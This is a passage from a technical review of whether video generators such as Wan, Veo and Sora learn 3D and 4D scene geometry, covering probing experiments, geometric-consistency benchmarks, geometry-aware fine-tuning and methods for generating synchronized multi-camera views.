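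In *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly trained the generator Stable Video Diffusion to output depth and surface orientation as if they were the next frames after a photograph. With about 59,000 synthetic examples, it rivaled some methods trained on more than 100 times as much data. Learning to generate video evidently makes it much easier for a network to learn geometry. But the generators in both projects also learned geometry from the labels, so the final scores do not measure how much they had learned beforehand.

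### Camera movement in the features

Bahmani and colleagues' 11.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 million captioned images and videos, with no camera data as input. To test whether it represents camera movement anyway, they passed 1,000 house-tour videos of 49 frames through it and fitted linear probes to each of its 32 blocks at eight noise levels. The probes predicted three rotation angles and three position coordinates for every frame. On 100 held-out videos, the best probes had an average rotation error of about 0.025 and a normalized translation error of about 0.48. Accuracy rose around block 9 and peaked between blocks 13 and 21.

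Bahmani and colleagues inferred that later blocks build on this camera information, so they fed camera instructions into only the first eight blocks. This improved visual quality by about 10%, which fits their inference, but they did not test the inference by altering the camera information inside the network.

Veo 3's features predict camera pose only about as well as DINOv2's. King and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the camera movement between the first and last frames of indoor clips, and its error was 1.10 with Veo 3's features and 1.08 with DINOv2's. Veo 3 did better on depth, with an average error of 7.5%, compared with 8.4% for an earlier frozen video encoder. In Huang and colleagues' test, by contrast, Wan had a large lead over DINOv2, but the two studies used different datasets, probes and measures, and such rankings depend heavily on these choices.

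Probes that compare frames may do some geometry of their own. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, limited this by reducing each frame to one vector z, processing each vector separately, and requiring the camera's movement to match the difference between two vectors:

camera movement ≈ W (φ(z₂) − φ(z₁))

Here W is a single table of weights that must work everywhere in the scene, and φ is either absent or a small trained network. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so it is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Without φ, the method failed, with an R² of −0.28 for DINOv2 and 0.09 for the video encoder V-JEPA. With φ, DINOv2 reached about 0.65, averaged over three indoor scenes. In the best room of another dataset, the method also worked on pairs of frames that showed almost no common surface, with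 0.71 for DINOv2 and 0.80 for V-JEPA, which matching the same objects in both images cannot explain.

These are favorable cases. Across 707 ScanNet scenes, R² was above zero in only 31% to 37%, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues also tested, without any training, whether frames with similar features come from nearby camera poses. Several video encoders scored 0.15 to 0.25, well below the DINO image models' 0.34 to 0.38. Chen and colleagues suggest that video models may mix spatial layout with motion.

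A probe can also succeed by using simple image cues, such as an object's size or the position of its shadow. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) tests for this in eight image models, but no video models. Each scene contains a red and a blue sphere on a checkered floor. As the camera moves, the renderer adjusts the camera's aim and focal length to keep the spheres' centers on the same two pixels. The probe must determine the direction from which the camera views the spheres. Ding fitted the probes on circular camera paths and tested them on elliptical paths, part of which ran through regions where no training camera had been.

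On familiar paths, probes recovered the direction from the models' features to within 2 to 7 degrees, but a small network given only measurements of the spheres and shadows did as well, with an error of 3.6 degrees. In the unfamiliar regions, that network's error rose to 63 degrees (random guessing gives 90), while probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. Testing a probe only near its training cameras therefore cannot show whether a model represents viewpoint or only a few image measurements. The models' advantage disappeared for some other shapes, and with scanned real objects no single encoding of direction worked across scenes.

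### Moving objects

Most of this evidence comes from still scenes. Chen and colleagues ran a preliminary test on three indoor sequences with people moving. With an adapter trained on other sequences, the camera's rotation was still readable (R² of 0.35 to 0.68), but its change of position was not (R² below zero). Change of position is harder to read even in still scenes, because parallax varies with distance.

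*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about how video generators represent moving objects. The team used a physics simulator to render 200 videos each of rolling objects, colliding balls and projectiles, so they knew the exact speed, direction and gravity. They added noise to the videos, passed them through Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and fitted linear probes to the models' features and, for comparison, to their input. At the strongest noise level, 10,000 times the power of the signal, probes on the input did no better than chance, but probes on Wan's and CogVideoX's features could recover speed and direction. Open-Sora needed much cleaner input before probes on its features could do the same.

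Probes could barely recover gravity and launch angle from the input, even without noise, but they could recover both from the features of all three models. Neither quantity is visible in a single frame, so the models must combine several frames to obtain them. They store the result in the patches around the object. The probes read the quantities more accurately from those patches, 1% to 2% of the total, than from an average over the whole video. They also worked to some extent with new backgrounds, object shapes and viewing angles. These results concern motion seen from one camera, and Kneifl and colleagues did not test whether the models also represent the far side of the object.

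Other video models may store motion less compactly. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of a video and found that motion was spread over many feature dimensions rather than held in a few variables. They caution that diffusion models may differ.

### Models whose training data researchers know

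Because the training data for commercial generators are undisclosed, smaller models provide better evidence about what models can learn from single-view footage. Chen and colleagues trained 16 versions of DINOv2 from scratch on the frames of one walking-tour video. With their adapter, R² for camera movement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the standard DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. Four identical training runs ranged from 0.08 to 0.35, so chance had a large influence. Most of the shortfall was in estimating how far the camera had moved, which requires knowing the usual sizes of things, and one walk provides few examples. Footage from one camera was enough to produce some usable information about camera movement, even though this training method treats frames as separate pictures and never learns to predict the next one.

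Some networks that learn to produce unseen views of a scene from a few images need no camera labels. According to Chen and colleagues, RUST learned from static scenes internal features whose arrangement corresponds to real camera parameters. RayZer, which Hanwen Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates the cameras from images without poses and uses only those estimates to render the views it has to reproduce during training. These are strong cases of geometry learned without 3D labels. However, the networks are designed to separate the camera from the scene, unlike an ordinary video generator, and they assume a static scene.

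Some models described as "self-supervised" are trained with camera labels. *Less Decoder is More Encoder* (Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for SNAP, a network that learns from view synthesis without depth or point labels. SNAP's encoder receives images without poses, but its decoder receives the true pose of every camera during training. Letting the decoder compare larger areas of the view it was generating improved the reconstructions but made the encoder's features worse for matching points and estimating camera poses. The decoder was filling in the picture from learned patterns of how images usually look, so the reconstructions depended less on the encoder's representation of the scene. A video generator's output could likewise improve without any improvement in its internal geometry.

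### Readable information and information the model uses

A successful probe shows that a property can be recovered from a model's features, but not that the model uses it. VGGT can recover depth from a video's pixels, so a layer that passes on most of its input keeps that information whether or not any later layer uses it. A probe may also rely on a cue that correlates with depth, such as an object's height in the image.

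To test whether a generator uses an internal feature, researchers can change the feature and observe the output. If a generator uses an internal value for the distance of a cup, changing that value from 2 m to 4 m should make the cup half as wide in the video. Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg tried this kind of experiment on the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2023. Linear probes could read depth and the location of the main object from the model's features, and editing those features changed the generated image accordingly.

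Ding's experiment on another image generator, PixArt-α, gave less clear results. A two-dimensional subspace that encodes viewing direction appears in the network's features at block 6. Erasing it raised the error of a direction probe at the next block from 7 to 37 degrees, so the information does carry over to later blocks. But when Ding set the direction to a new value while the network regenerated an image, the viewpoint turned by at most 7 degrees, even when the requested turn was 90 or 180 degrees. The edits instead changed the shadows, the floor texture and the material of the spheres. Ding explains that the edits affected the patches around the spheres, whereas the evidence for the viewpoint is spread over the floor, shadows and background.

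Video generators have given more encouraging results. Kneifl and colleagues made an object roll the opposite way by adding the direction found by one of their probes to a model's features. Hou and Rupprecht (2026), cited in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026), controlled a video model's camera without further training by manipulating its features geometrically, which suggests that the spatial layout of the features affects the output. However, Kneifl and colleagues describe a study by Esmati and colleagues (2026) in which the layers where information was easiest to read were not the ones that most influenced the output.

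Brodjian and colleagues examined the gap between reading and editing in a world simple enough to check every answer. In their Rayworld, two discs move at constant speed across a flat space, and an observer sees them only as a row of 128 pixels. A small transformer learns to predict the next row from the earlier ones. A linear probe recovered the positions and velocities of the discs from its features with an R² of 0.87. The researchers then moved one disc to a new place by making the smallest change to the features h that would make the probe report the new state:

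new h = h + W⁺ (target state − state the probe reads now)

After the edit with W⁺, which reverses the probe's weights, the probe's output matched the new position exactly, but the predicted row barely reflected it, and its error relative to the edited world fell by only 4%. A second method learned to translate a description of the discs directly into features, and replacing the features with its output cut the error by 66%. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the network holds a partly drawn version of the next row instead of a list of positions, and that the second method works by writing such a drawing into the features.

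They also probed a network with random, untrained weights. With a slightly larger probe, this network scored within 0.03 of the trained one in every version of Rayworld except one, in which discs disappeared for several frames and the network had to remember where they were. Training clearly improved the score in that version. Probes of hidden objects are therefore stronger evidence of a learned world state than probes of visible ones, but the depth and point-map tests on large generators cover only visible surfaces.

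The last experiment by Brodjian and colleagues bears directly on single-view training. They showed each moment from a different viewpoint and made the network fix its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so that state had to serve every possible viewpoint. With eight pixels per row, this made editing through the probe much more effective. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.55 on a scale from −1 (the prediction matches the old world) to +1 (it matches the edited one). The gain was smaller with 128 pixels, and it vanished when the network could access the whole history while generating the next row.

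This experiment still provides only one view at each moment, so a single camera can in principle push a model toward a proper world state if its movements are hard to predict. Ordinary footage seldom meets that condition because cameras move smoothly. A generator like Sora also lets every patch attend to every frame during generation, much like the version of Rayworld in which the gain vanished. Interactive models that must respond to a user's next move come closer to the right conditions if they compress past frames instead of attending to all of them again.

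## Are generated videos geometrically consistent, and does added 3D training help?

The best current generators keep neighboring frames almost perfectly consistent with a single static scene, but consistency is weaker across a whole clip and declines as clips get longer. Extra training aimed at geometry removes some of these errors and helps show what plain video training left unlearned. If a small correction is enough, the model had probably learned the geometry but didn't reproduce it accurately in its videos, whereas if only new 3D information helps, the geometry was probably missing.

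### Testing a clip that has no real scene

There is no original scene to compare a generated clip with, so researchers check whether any single scene could have produced all its frames. The simplest method relies on the epipolar constraint, by which a static point in one frame has to lie on a particular line in another. Software matches points between two frames and finds the matrix F that best describes the camera's movement between them. It then measures how badly the matches violate the constraint, often with the Sampson error:

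error = (x′ᵀ F x)² / (|g|² + |g′|²)

Here x and x′ are the positions of a matched point in the two frames, and g and g′ are the rates at which x′ᵀ F x changes as each position shifts. The result is approximately the total squared distance the two points must move to satisfy the constraint. For example, if a phone slides sideways and a point on the rim of a generated cup rises by two pixels between frames, moving each point one pixel toward the other's row satisfies the constraint, so the error is 1² + 1² = 2.

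This measure can't detect errors along the epipolar line. Suppose the phone moves 10 cm per step, and the cup stays at the same height in the image but shifts 50 pixels in one step and 25 in the next. Each pair of frames satisfies the constraint, but the first shift implies the cup is 2 m away and the second implies 4 m. Kupyn, Uscidda and colleagues (2025) used the Sampson error to train a model in *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models*. They also warn that repetitive textures, a lack of distinctive features or motion blur can make a bad clip score well or a good one score badly.

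Depth-based tests can detect the cup's jump. A reconstruction network estimates each frame's camera pose and depths, and the test projects pixels from one frame into another to check whether the depths agree. MEt3R, a learned measure, compares appearance instead. It uses geometry from a reconstruction network to warp one frame's image features to another frame's viewpoint, then measures how much the two sets differ.

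A clip can pass every comparison between pairs of frames and still not fit a single 3D scene. To test for this, Lu and colleagues build a scene of 3D Gaussians from 64 frames, render it from the camera poses of 16 other frames, and compare the renders with those generated frames. Older versions of this test first estimate the camera poses by matching points across the clip. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), a benchmark for robot video models, measures the number of Gaussians recovered, which drops when the frames are too incoherent, and how many matches remain correct as the gap between frames grows. When pose estimation fails, researchers often drop the clip, so an average over successful reconstructions can leave out the worst videos.

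A clip that barely moves scores well on all of these tests. A single image repeated for five seconds is perfectly consistent, and a blurry clip has little detail that could mismatch. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of movement in *WorldExam*, a benchmark of 20 video models. They gave the model NeoVerse the same camera paths at different scales. Its 3D consistency score was 99.9 out of 100 when the camera moved a tenth of the normal distance, 98.2 at the normal distance and 96.3 at twice that distance. A measure of pixel agreement fell much further, from 80 to 62. Scores for two models are therefore hard to compare if one moves its camera less.

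People can judge clips on which the software fails. But when Kupyn and colleagues asked annotators to label videos for geometric consistency, the annotators relied on visible artifacts and unstable motion, which also reflect general video quality. Annotators can also overlook errors that build up slowly.

### From the first Sora clips to trained detectors

Soon after Sora's launch, Xuanyi Li and colleagues reconstructed its sample videos in 3D and reported their findings in *Sora Generates Videos with Stunning Geometrical Consistency* (2024). But OpenAI had chosen those samples, and researchers could not yet generate their own.

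Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a less favorable result in *What Matters in Detecting AI-Generated Videos like Sora?* They trained a network to distinguish real stock footage from clips that Stable Video Diffusion had generated from frames of the same footage. One version, which received only estimated depth maps, without colors or textures, classified 92% of new clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It also reached 80% on a mix of real videos and 75 Sora clips, although it had not been trained on any Sora output. The depth maps showed objects changing size between frames and passing through or in front of one another in impossible ways.

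The same group developed the idea into a measure called L3DE, which Chang, Liu and colleagues presented at ICCV in *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World*. They trained a new network to distinguish 80,000 real clips from 80,000 generated ones using appearance features, the motion of pixels between frames, and depth. A clip's score is the network's confidence that it is real. L3DE requires no camera poses, which helps because pose estimation often fails on generated video. The team applied it to 539 clips from each of eight generators, including Sora, Kling 2.1 and Runway Gen-3, with 14,000 real clips as a reference. They found persistent gaps between generated and real video, such as a basketball and a hoop that blocked each other in the wrong order.

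L3DE only partly measures geometry. On generated clips that software could reconstruct, Chang and colleagues compared L3DE's ranking with a ranking by reconstruction quality. The correlation was 0.76 for the combined score (1 would mean the same order) and 0.72 for appearance alone, but only 0.31 for depth alone. A detector learns whatever separates real clips from generated ones, including flickering textures unrelated to 3D. L3DE's generated training clips also came from Stable Video Diffusion, which was already much weaker than the commercial generators, and newer models may make different mistakes.

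### What the 2026 benchmarks measured

In the newest tests, the remaining problem is consistency over longer distances in time and space. Yang and colleagues tested seven commercial text-to-video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 2.5. They projected pixels from one frame of a static scene into a nearby frame and back, and measured how far each landed from its starting point. The generators scored between 97.3 and 99.9 out of 100. Scores this close to the maximum can hardly rank the models, and the test doesn't measure whether frames far apart agree.

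Swapping the reconstruction network changed these scores by less than 1.5 points. But it cut Veo 3.1's score for following camera instructions from 41 to 21, so two networks can give very different estimates of how the camera moved in the same generated clip. *Illusion or Integrity?*, another 2026 benchmark, tries to make comparisons fairer by using identical prompts and random seeds for Sora, Runway and Wan, and by varying each geometric difficulty, such as how planar a scene is, separately.

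Lu and colleagues' *Orbia* measures 3D self-consistency with one score that combines how well depth and features agree between frames, how consistent scale is across regions of the image, and the test on held-out frames. They tested eight generators that start from an image and a text prompt and 19 interactive world models that follow camera or action commands. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Visual quality | Following camera instructions | 3D self-consistency |
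|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Super | 79.0 | 27.9 | 74.6 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 77.0 | 43.2 | 72.5 |
| LTX 2.5 | 78.0 | 26.5 | 71.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 77.1 | 36.1 | 71.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 77.4 | 38.6 | 71.3 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 78.1 | 32.5 | 69.4 |
| Wan 2.7 | 76.5 | 31.3 | 64.2 |
| LongCat | 77.3 | 23.8 | 64.1 |
| Average of 19 interactive models | 71.8 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

The ordinary generators have nearly equal visual quality but differ by ten points in self-consistency, so visual quality is a poor guide to geometric consistency. Across these eight models, the rank correlation between visual quality and the average of Orbia's three consistency scores was 0.21. The generators also scored ten points higher on self-consistency, on average, than the interactive models, although several of the interactive models store explicit 3D information.

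Part of that lead may come from easier camera paths. When Lu and colleagues asked for an orbit around an object, the ordinary generators scored 13 for following the instruction, compared with 53 for the interactive models. A model that doesn't circle the object never has to draw its far side. HY-WorldPlay and Cosmos3-Nano, two interactive models that nearly matched the best generators on self-consistency, were among the worst at following the requested camera path. But easier paths can't be the whole explanation, because self-consistency and camera following were almost unrelated across all 19 interactive models, with a rank correlation of 0.09 in short videos.

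Geometric consistency declines during longer clips. Over one minute, the generators' local geometry scores fell by an average of 7 points, while their visual quality scores fell by 2. Wan 2.7 lost 16 points for geometry and 3 for visual quality. Viewers who judge only how the frames look would miss most of the decline.

These results cover static scenes. Yang and colleagues dropped the 3D measure for videos with moving subjects because the subjects' movement breaks the matches between frames. The scores are therefore evidence of 3D consistency, but these methods leave 4D consistency largely untested.

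### Training a model to prefer its own consistent clips

Kupyn and colleagues asked whether a model could improve by learning which of its own videos obey the epipolar constraint. They used the version of Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters and had it generate three videos for each prompt, describing static scenes filmed by a moving camera. They ranked the three by Sampson error and trained the model on pairs of a better and a worse clip, using a method called direct preference optimization:

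loss = −log σ(−(β/2) × [(E_better − E_better,ref) − (E_worse − E_worse,ref)])

E is the model's denoising error on a clip, and "ref" marks the error of the original, frozen model. β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model becomes better than the original at denoising the consistent clip, or worse at denoising the inconsistent one. The epipolar test only has to rank the clips, so it can run outside the network as ordinary software.

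The researchers trained only a small adapter added to the network, for two days on four graphics processors. Annotators judged 71.8% of the videos consistent after the training, up from 54.1% for the original model. The Sampson error fell by 31%, from 0.190 to 0.131. Reconstructions from 80% of the frames predicted the remaining frames with about 17% less squared error, which matters more because the training did not optimize that measure directly.

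A model can exploit this kind of training by generating videos with less movement, so Kupyn and colleagues added a term that rewards variation over time. A score for the amount of movement fell from 0.751 to 0.627 without the term and to 0.710 with it. A much stronger term raised the score to 0.860, but the Sampson error returned to 0.192 and the quality of the motion collapsed. Some of the gain in consistency may therefore come from reduced movement, though the drop from 0.751 to 0.710 is small compared with the drop in error.

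The choice of measure also affected the result. Ranking clips with MEt3R instead produced a model with a Sampson error of 0.176, barely better than the original. The two trained models had the same MEt3R score, 0.049, so MEt3R missed a difference that the epipolar test detected. Using SEA-RAFT, a pixel-matching network, biased the model toward oversaturated scenes. Kupyn and colleagues think simple, fixed geometric rules are harder to exploit than learned measures.

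Training on real footage of static scenes worked less well. The model reproduced the narrow range of camera paths and places in the data. On three benchmarks that included moving scenes, a learned video-quality metric rated its output above the original model's only 35% to 47% of the time, compared with 58% to 59% for the epipolar version. This suggests that the benefit extends to scenes with moving objects, but the metric covers appearance, motion and match to the prompt, and does not test whether moving objects keep a coherent shape in 3D.

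### Adding geometry inside the model

In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) froze a small autoregressive video model and trained a decoder to predict depth from its features. The decoder did not produce meaningful depth maps, and the researchers concluded that training on raw video alone had taught the model little 3D structure.

Their remedy is to make the model's features resemble those of the 3D reconstruction network VGGT. A small added network f converts the video model's features h for each patch into the format of VGGT's features y, and training lowers

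direction loss = −average of cos(y, f(h))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size. A second small network therefore has to recover the size of VGGT's features, which can also carry information about geometry. Wu and colleagues add both losses to the usual denoising error. Penalizing the squared difference between the two sets of features instead wrecked the model.

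In a test on RealEstate10K, a collection of house-tour videos, the method generated 256 frames from one image and a list of camera poses. The FVD, a distance between the statistics of generated and real videos, fell from 364 to 243 (lower is better). People's ratings of whether objects stayed consistent rose from 2.7 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

A comparison in the same study weakens the case that geometry produced these gains. Wu and colleagues also aligned the video model with DINOv2, which was trained without 3D labels. This cut the FVD to 297, more than half of the full improvement, and lowered the error in projecting points between views from 0.358 to 0.334, the same drop as with VGGT. Aligning a small generator with the features of almost any strong vision network may therefore help. VGGT did better on FVD and human ratings, but those measures also reflect general quality.

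*GeoVideo* (Bai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the video generator CogVideoX to predict geometry explicitly, producing a depth map with every frame. The method combines the depth maps into one point cloud, projects it back into each frame, and penalizes differences between the projected and predicted depth. In videos with moving objects, a small network marks the pixels that are probably moving, and the method aligns those only with similar pixels in adjacent frames.

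An ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time, separates their effects on static scenes:

| Version of CogVideoX | Consistency score (higher is better) | Reprojection error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.2 | 4.58 |
| Fine-tuned on videos of static scenes | 66.4 | 3.91 |
| Also trained to predict depth | 71.3 | 3.36 |
| Also trained with the geometric loss | 77.2 | 2.52 |

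About a third of the total gain in the consistency score came from ordinary fine-tuning on footage of one camera moving through a static scene. That step added no geometric signal, which suggests that the choice of single-camera footage matters. But Bai and colleagues tested on scenes from the same collection, DL3DV, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity. They also measured consistency with VGGT, the network from which the method learned its camera estimates, so training and testing may share errors. The geometric loss ignores depth disagreements above a threshold of 0.05, which protects training from unreliable matches but leaves the largest errors uncorrected.

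FantasyWorld likewise attaches a 3D decoder to a video model, and the decoder outputs the 3D position of each visible pixel. In Lu and colleagues' tests, FantasyWorld ranked second of the 19 interactive models on how well features agree between pairs of views, but second to last on one measure of how well a reconstruction predicts unseen frames. Yang and colleagues scored it 98.6 on consistency between nearby frames, no better than most commercial generators. Neither benchmark tested FantasyWorld without its 3D decoder, so we can't tell from them how much the decoder contributed. But the results show that predicting 3D positions during training doesn't guarantee that a whole clip fits a single 3D scene.

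### World-R1 and the loss of movement

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *World-R1*, which requires no training videos. They wrote about 3,000 scene descriptions with help from Google's Gemini models. Phrases such as "push in" or "orbit left" determine a camera path, and the software shifts the initial noise from frame to frame to match how that movement would shift the image. The model generates a group of clips for each prompt, and another network, Depth Anything 3, reconstructs each clip as a scene of 3D Gaussians.

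The reward has four parts. A vision-language model looks at the reconstructed scene from a new viewpoint, which can expose flaws that the original camera path hides. Software checks how closely the reconstruction reproduces the generated frames and how closely the camera followed the requested path. A fourth part scores the look of individual frames. Training makes clips that beat the average of their group more likely:

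advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Wang and colleagues report that the reconstructions matched the generated videos 10.2 decibels better for one of their trained models and 7.9 decibels better for the other, which means about 10 times and 6 times less squared error. These gains are large, but the models had trained on a closely related reward. They also found gains on a measure of multi-view consistency that doesn't depend on reconstruction, which makes it less likely that the models had only learned to score well with one network.

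Rewards like this one favor strict 3D consistency, so they can suppress non-rigid motion, such as a walking person or a flag in the wind. A static reconstruction cannot represent an arm that is raised in frame 10 and lowered in frame 40, so it blurs the arm or leaves it out. This worsens the match with the video and lowers the reward. The easiest way to raise the reward is to keep the person still, which removes the motion that makes the scene 4D.

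Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by pausing the 3D reward after every 100 training steps. During each pause, the model trains only on prompts from a set of about 500 that describe highly dynamic scenes, and only the reward for how frames look applies. This relieves the pressure against movement, but the remaining reward scores frames one at a time, so it doesn't teach the model to move things correctly. A proper solution would reward the model for keeping a moving body's shape coherent from every viewpoint while allowing the body to change posture. Kupyn and colleagues point to GeoFlow and VGGRPO, two methods from 2026 that compute rewards for dynamic scenes.

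### Was the geometry missing or badly expressed?

The best evidence that geometry was missing is that Wu and colleagues tried and failed to read depth from their model. But that model was small, with seven layers and 256 by 256 pixel images, while probes have read accurate 3D positions from the features of large generators such as Wan. Wu and colleagues' result probably describes what a small network learns from limited video, and it doesn't carry over to the models OpenAI's claim is about.

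Kupyn and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the model had already learned geometry but expressed it badly. The model itself generated every clip in their training set, and the epipolar rule contains no information about what scenes look like, so the rule could only select among videos the model could already make. The model was already making consistent videos about half the time. Kupyn and colleagues add that the early denoising steps settle the general motion, while geometric errors often arise later, when the model fills in fine detail. This pattern would be expected from a model that gets the overall scene right but renders some parts slightly wrong, and the ordinary training loss hardly penalizes such small mistakes.

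*World-R1* also assumes that large video models already contain rich 3D information and only need help to express it. Its results are weaker evidence for this, because the reward comes from a network trained on 3D data and could have added geometry that the generator lacked.

For static scenes and large models, most of the evidence suggests that the models had already learned the geometry but didn't reliably reproduce it in their videos. This doesn't show that they learned it from single-view footage, because Wan's training videos may have included multi-view material. The epipolar result therefore shows what a model can learn from mixed video collections. After the correction, annotators still found 28% of the videos inconsistent. We can't tell from these experiments whether more of the same training would fix those videos or whether the model lacks something it needs for them.

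## Can a model trained on single-camera video show one moment from several cameras?

Generators trained mostly on single-camera video can show one moment from several cameras, but all the systems described here need help to do it. Developers tie the views together with a shared 3D reconstruction or with attention between views, and most also train the generator on some synchronized multi-camera footage. The central question is how much of the result comes from the generator and how much from these additions.

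If multi-view 4D consistency is emergent, a generator already makes simultaneous views agree when asked for them. A weaker possibility is that the generator has an unlockable prior, meaning it has learned much of what the task requires, such as how a walking person looks from behind, but needs some further training or steering before its views agree. In that case, the unmodified generator should fail, a little multi-view data should fix most of the failure, and the same data should help a randomly initialized network much less.

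### What an ordinary generator can already produce

According to *4Real-Video-V2*, standard video models can turn a text prompt into a clip from a fixed camera or into a frozen-time clip, in which the camera moves around a scene at a single instant. On the grid for the walk past the cup, these clips fill one row and one column. They share a cell, so they cover seven of the fifteen cells.

Frozen-time clips are weak evidence of 4D consistency, because nothing in them moves and a model needs only 3D consistency to generate them. A model may also have learned the effect from frozen-time shots in its training video. The hard part is generating the other eight cells, which show the person at other instants from other sides.

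### Steering a generator without synchronized footage

*TrajectoryCrafter* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes a video and generates a version that follows a new camera path. A depth network estimates the distance of every pixel, which lets the system turn each frame into a cloud of colored points. If the phone filmed the cup from the front, rendering these points from the left shows the front of the cup in the right place, with a hole where the phone did not record anything. A generator adapted from CogVideoX receives this incomplete picture and the original video, and fills in the holes.

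Synchronized multi-camera footage of moving scenes is scarce, so Yu and colleagues trained the system without any. They made 60,000 training pairs from ordinary single-camera videos. For each pair, the software renders the video's 3D points from a random new viewpoint, converts that rendering back into 3D points, and renders those from the original viewpoint. The result has the kinds of holes that a real change of camera causes, and the original video is the training target. Another 120,000 samples came from footage of one camera moving through static scenes.

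Yu and colleagues tested the system on five of the iPhone scenes that Gao and colleagues had recorded with additional fixed cameras, so they could compare each generated view with a real one. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. Their system scored 14.2 decibels, compared with 10.8 for Generative Camera Dolly (GCD), an earlier model trained on simulated synchronized video. It therefore made less than half the squared error without training on such video, although it also had a depth network and a different base model. The match was still poor, because at 14.2 decibels the typical pixel is off by about a fifth of the full brightness range.

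This system generates video from one camera per run, and videos from separate runs are inconsistent with each other. *ChronosObserver* reduces these inconsistencies without changing the generator's weights. It generates the views one after another while building up a store of 3D points. The store starts with points from the input video, some for the static background and others for the moving parts at each instant. After the generator finishes the left view, a depth network estimates that view's depths, and the software adds its points to the store. The right view then has to be consistent with both the input video and what the generator filled in for the left view.

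The points influence every denoising step. Each set of points gives its own incomplete picture c of the new view, and the software combines the network's predictions for all of them:

combined prediction = w₁ ε(z, c₁) + w₂ ε(z, c₂) + …

Here z is the partly denoised view, ε(z, c) is the noise the network predicts when picture c guides it, and the weights w sum to 1 at every position. A set of points has more influence where it covers the new view.

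The researchers tested the method on 30 videos with five camera positions each, using MEt3R to compare neighboring views at the same instant. The average error was 0.164, compared with 0.193 for Yu and colleagues' system. Removing the points from generated views raised the error by less than 1% when the new cameras stood at positions the filming camera had passed through, but by 25% when they stood outside its path. Sharing generated content between views therefore helps most when the input video shows little of what the new cameras see.

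*ChronosObserver* attributes the original disagreement between views to uncoupled runs rather than to a limit of the model's ability. The results partly support this, since the same weights produced more consistent views. But depth networks and a store of points outside the generator keep the scene consistent. The experiment therefore shows that the generator can follow a consistent scene supplied by other software, not that it can maintain one itself. MEt3R is also an imperfect measure of consistency, as Kupyn and colleagues' experiments showed.

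### Attention between cameras

A more direct solution is to generate all the views together and let their patches exchange information. *SynCamMaster* (2024) adds a synchronization module to a pretrained text-to-video model so that it generates one video for each of several fixed cameras. The user specifies each camera's rotation and position. According to *4Real-Video-V2*, the method controls viewpoints well, but the views are often inconsistent with each other because it was trained on a few widely separated views.

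*4Real-Video-V2* adds no parameters to its 11-billion-parameter base model. The attention layers that already connect frames of one video also connect cameras, but a patch can use information from another patch only if the two share a viewpoint or an instant. With four cameras and 21 latent frames, each patch can use information from 24 of the 84 frames. This limits the computation that Fiebelman and colleagues described, because the four clips need about 4.6 times as many comparisons as one clip, instead of 16 times.

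The model also needs information about which camera each patch comes from. The researchers give a patch from camera v at time t the position v × T + t, where T is the longest clip the model supports. This numbers the second camera's clip as if it were a later part of one long video. A mechanism that learned to match a cup between frame 5 and frame 70 can then match it between two cameras. This works without new parameters, which suggests that the model had already learned most of the matching it needs from single-view training, although the researchers did retrain the attention layers for 4,000 steps.

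None of that training used real synchronized footage of moving scenes. Some of the data was simulated and showed animated objects from several sides. Some was ordinary video whose frames the researchers warped as if each were a flat picture seen from different angles. The rest showed static scenes, with frames repeated to stand in for the passing of time.

The team compared three ways of connecting the views. On a real multi-camera dataset, shared attention layers scored 23.2 decibels, parallel attention branches 22.9, and alternating layers 22.7. On isolated 3D objects, the first two scored 22.5 and 21.4, but the alternating layers, which *SynCamMaster* also uses, failed with a score of 5.9.

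### Sharing the noise

Separate runs disagree partly because each starts from its own random noise. Zanjani, Karnewar and colleagues (2026), in *SyncVid*, address this cause directly by attaching the noise to the scene. Their method reconstructs the input video as a moving cloud of 3D Gaussians and gives each Gaussian i a fixed list of random numbers zᵢ. The noise at pixel p of any camera is then

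noise at p = (Σ wᵢ zᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the contribution of Gaussian i to that pixel. The division keeps the noise at the strength the generator expects. Two cameras that see the same patch of the person's coat start from nearly the same noise there, and the noise moves with the coat. Parts of the scene that the input video never showed get their noise from a large box around the scene.

Neighboring pixels share Gaussians, so their noise is similar, and the generator was not originally trained on noise like this. Zanjani and colleagues correct this by rotating each pixel's noise by an amount that depends on its 3D position. Neighboring pixels then have different noise, while two cameras looking at the same point still have matching noise there.

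They trained small adapters on 36,000 simulated video pairs from the game engine Unreal Engine 5. They also made about 13,500 pairs from single-camera footage of static scenes by cutting each clip in the middle and reversing the first half, so that both halves start from the same frame and follow different camera paths. This works only for static scenes, because a person walking in the scene would appear to walk backwards in the reversed half.

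In an ablation, the shared noise raised the number of pixels that software could match between views from 222 to 267 (20%). Shared noise without the correction for neighboring pixels lowered the number to 208. Independent noise therefore does cause disagreement between views, but fairly little once a model has trained on paired views.

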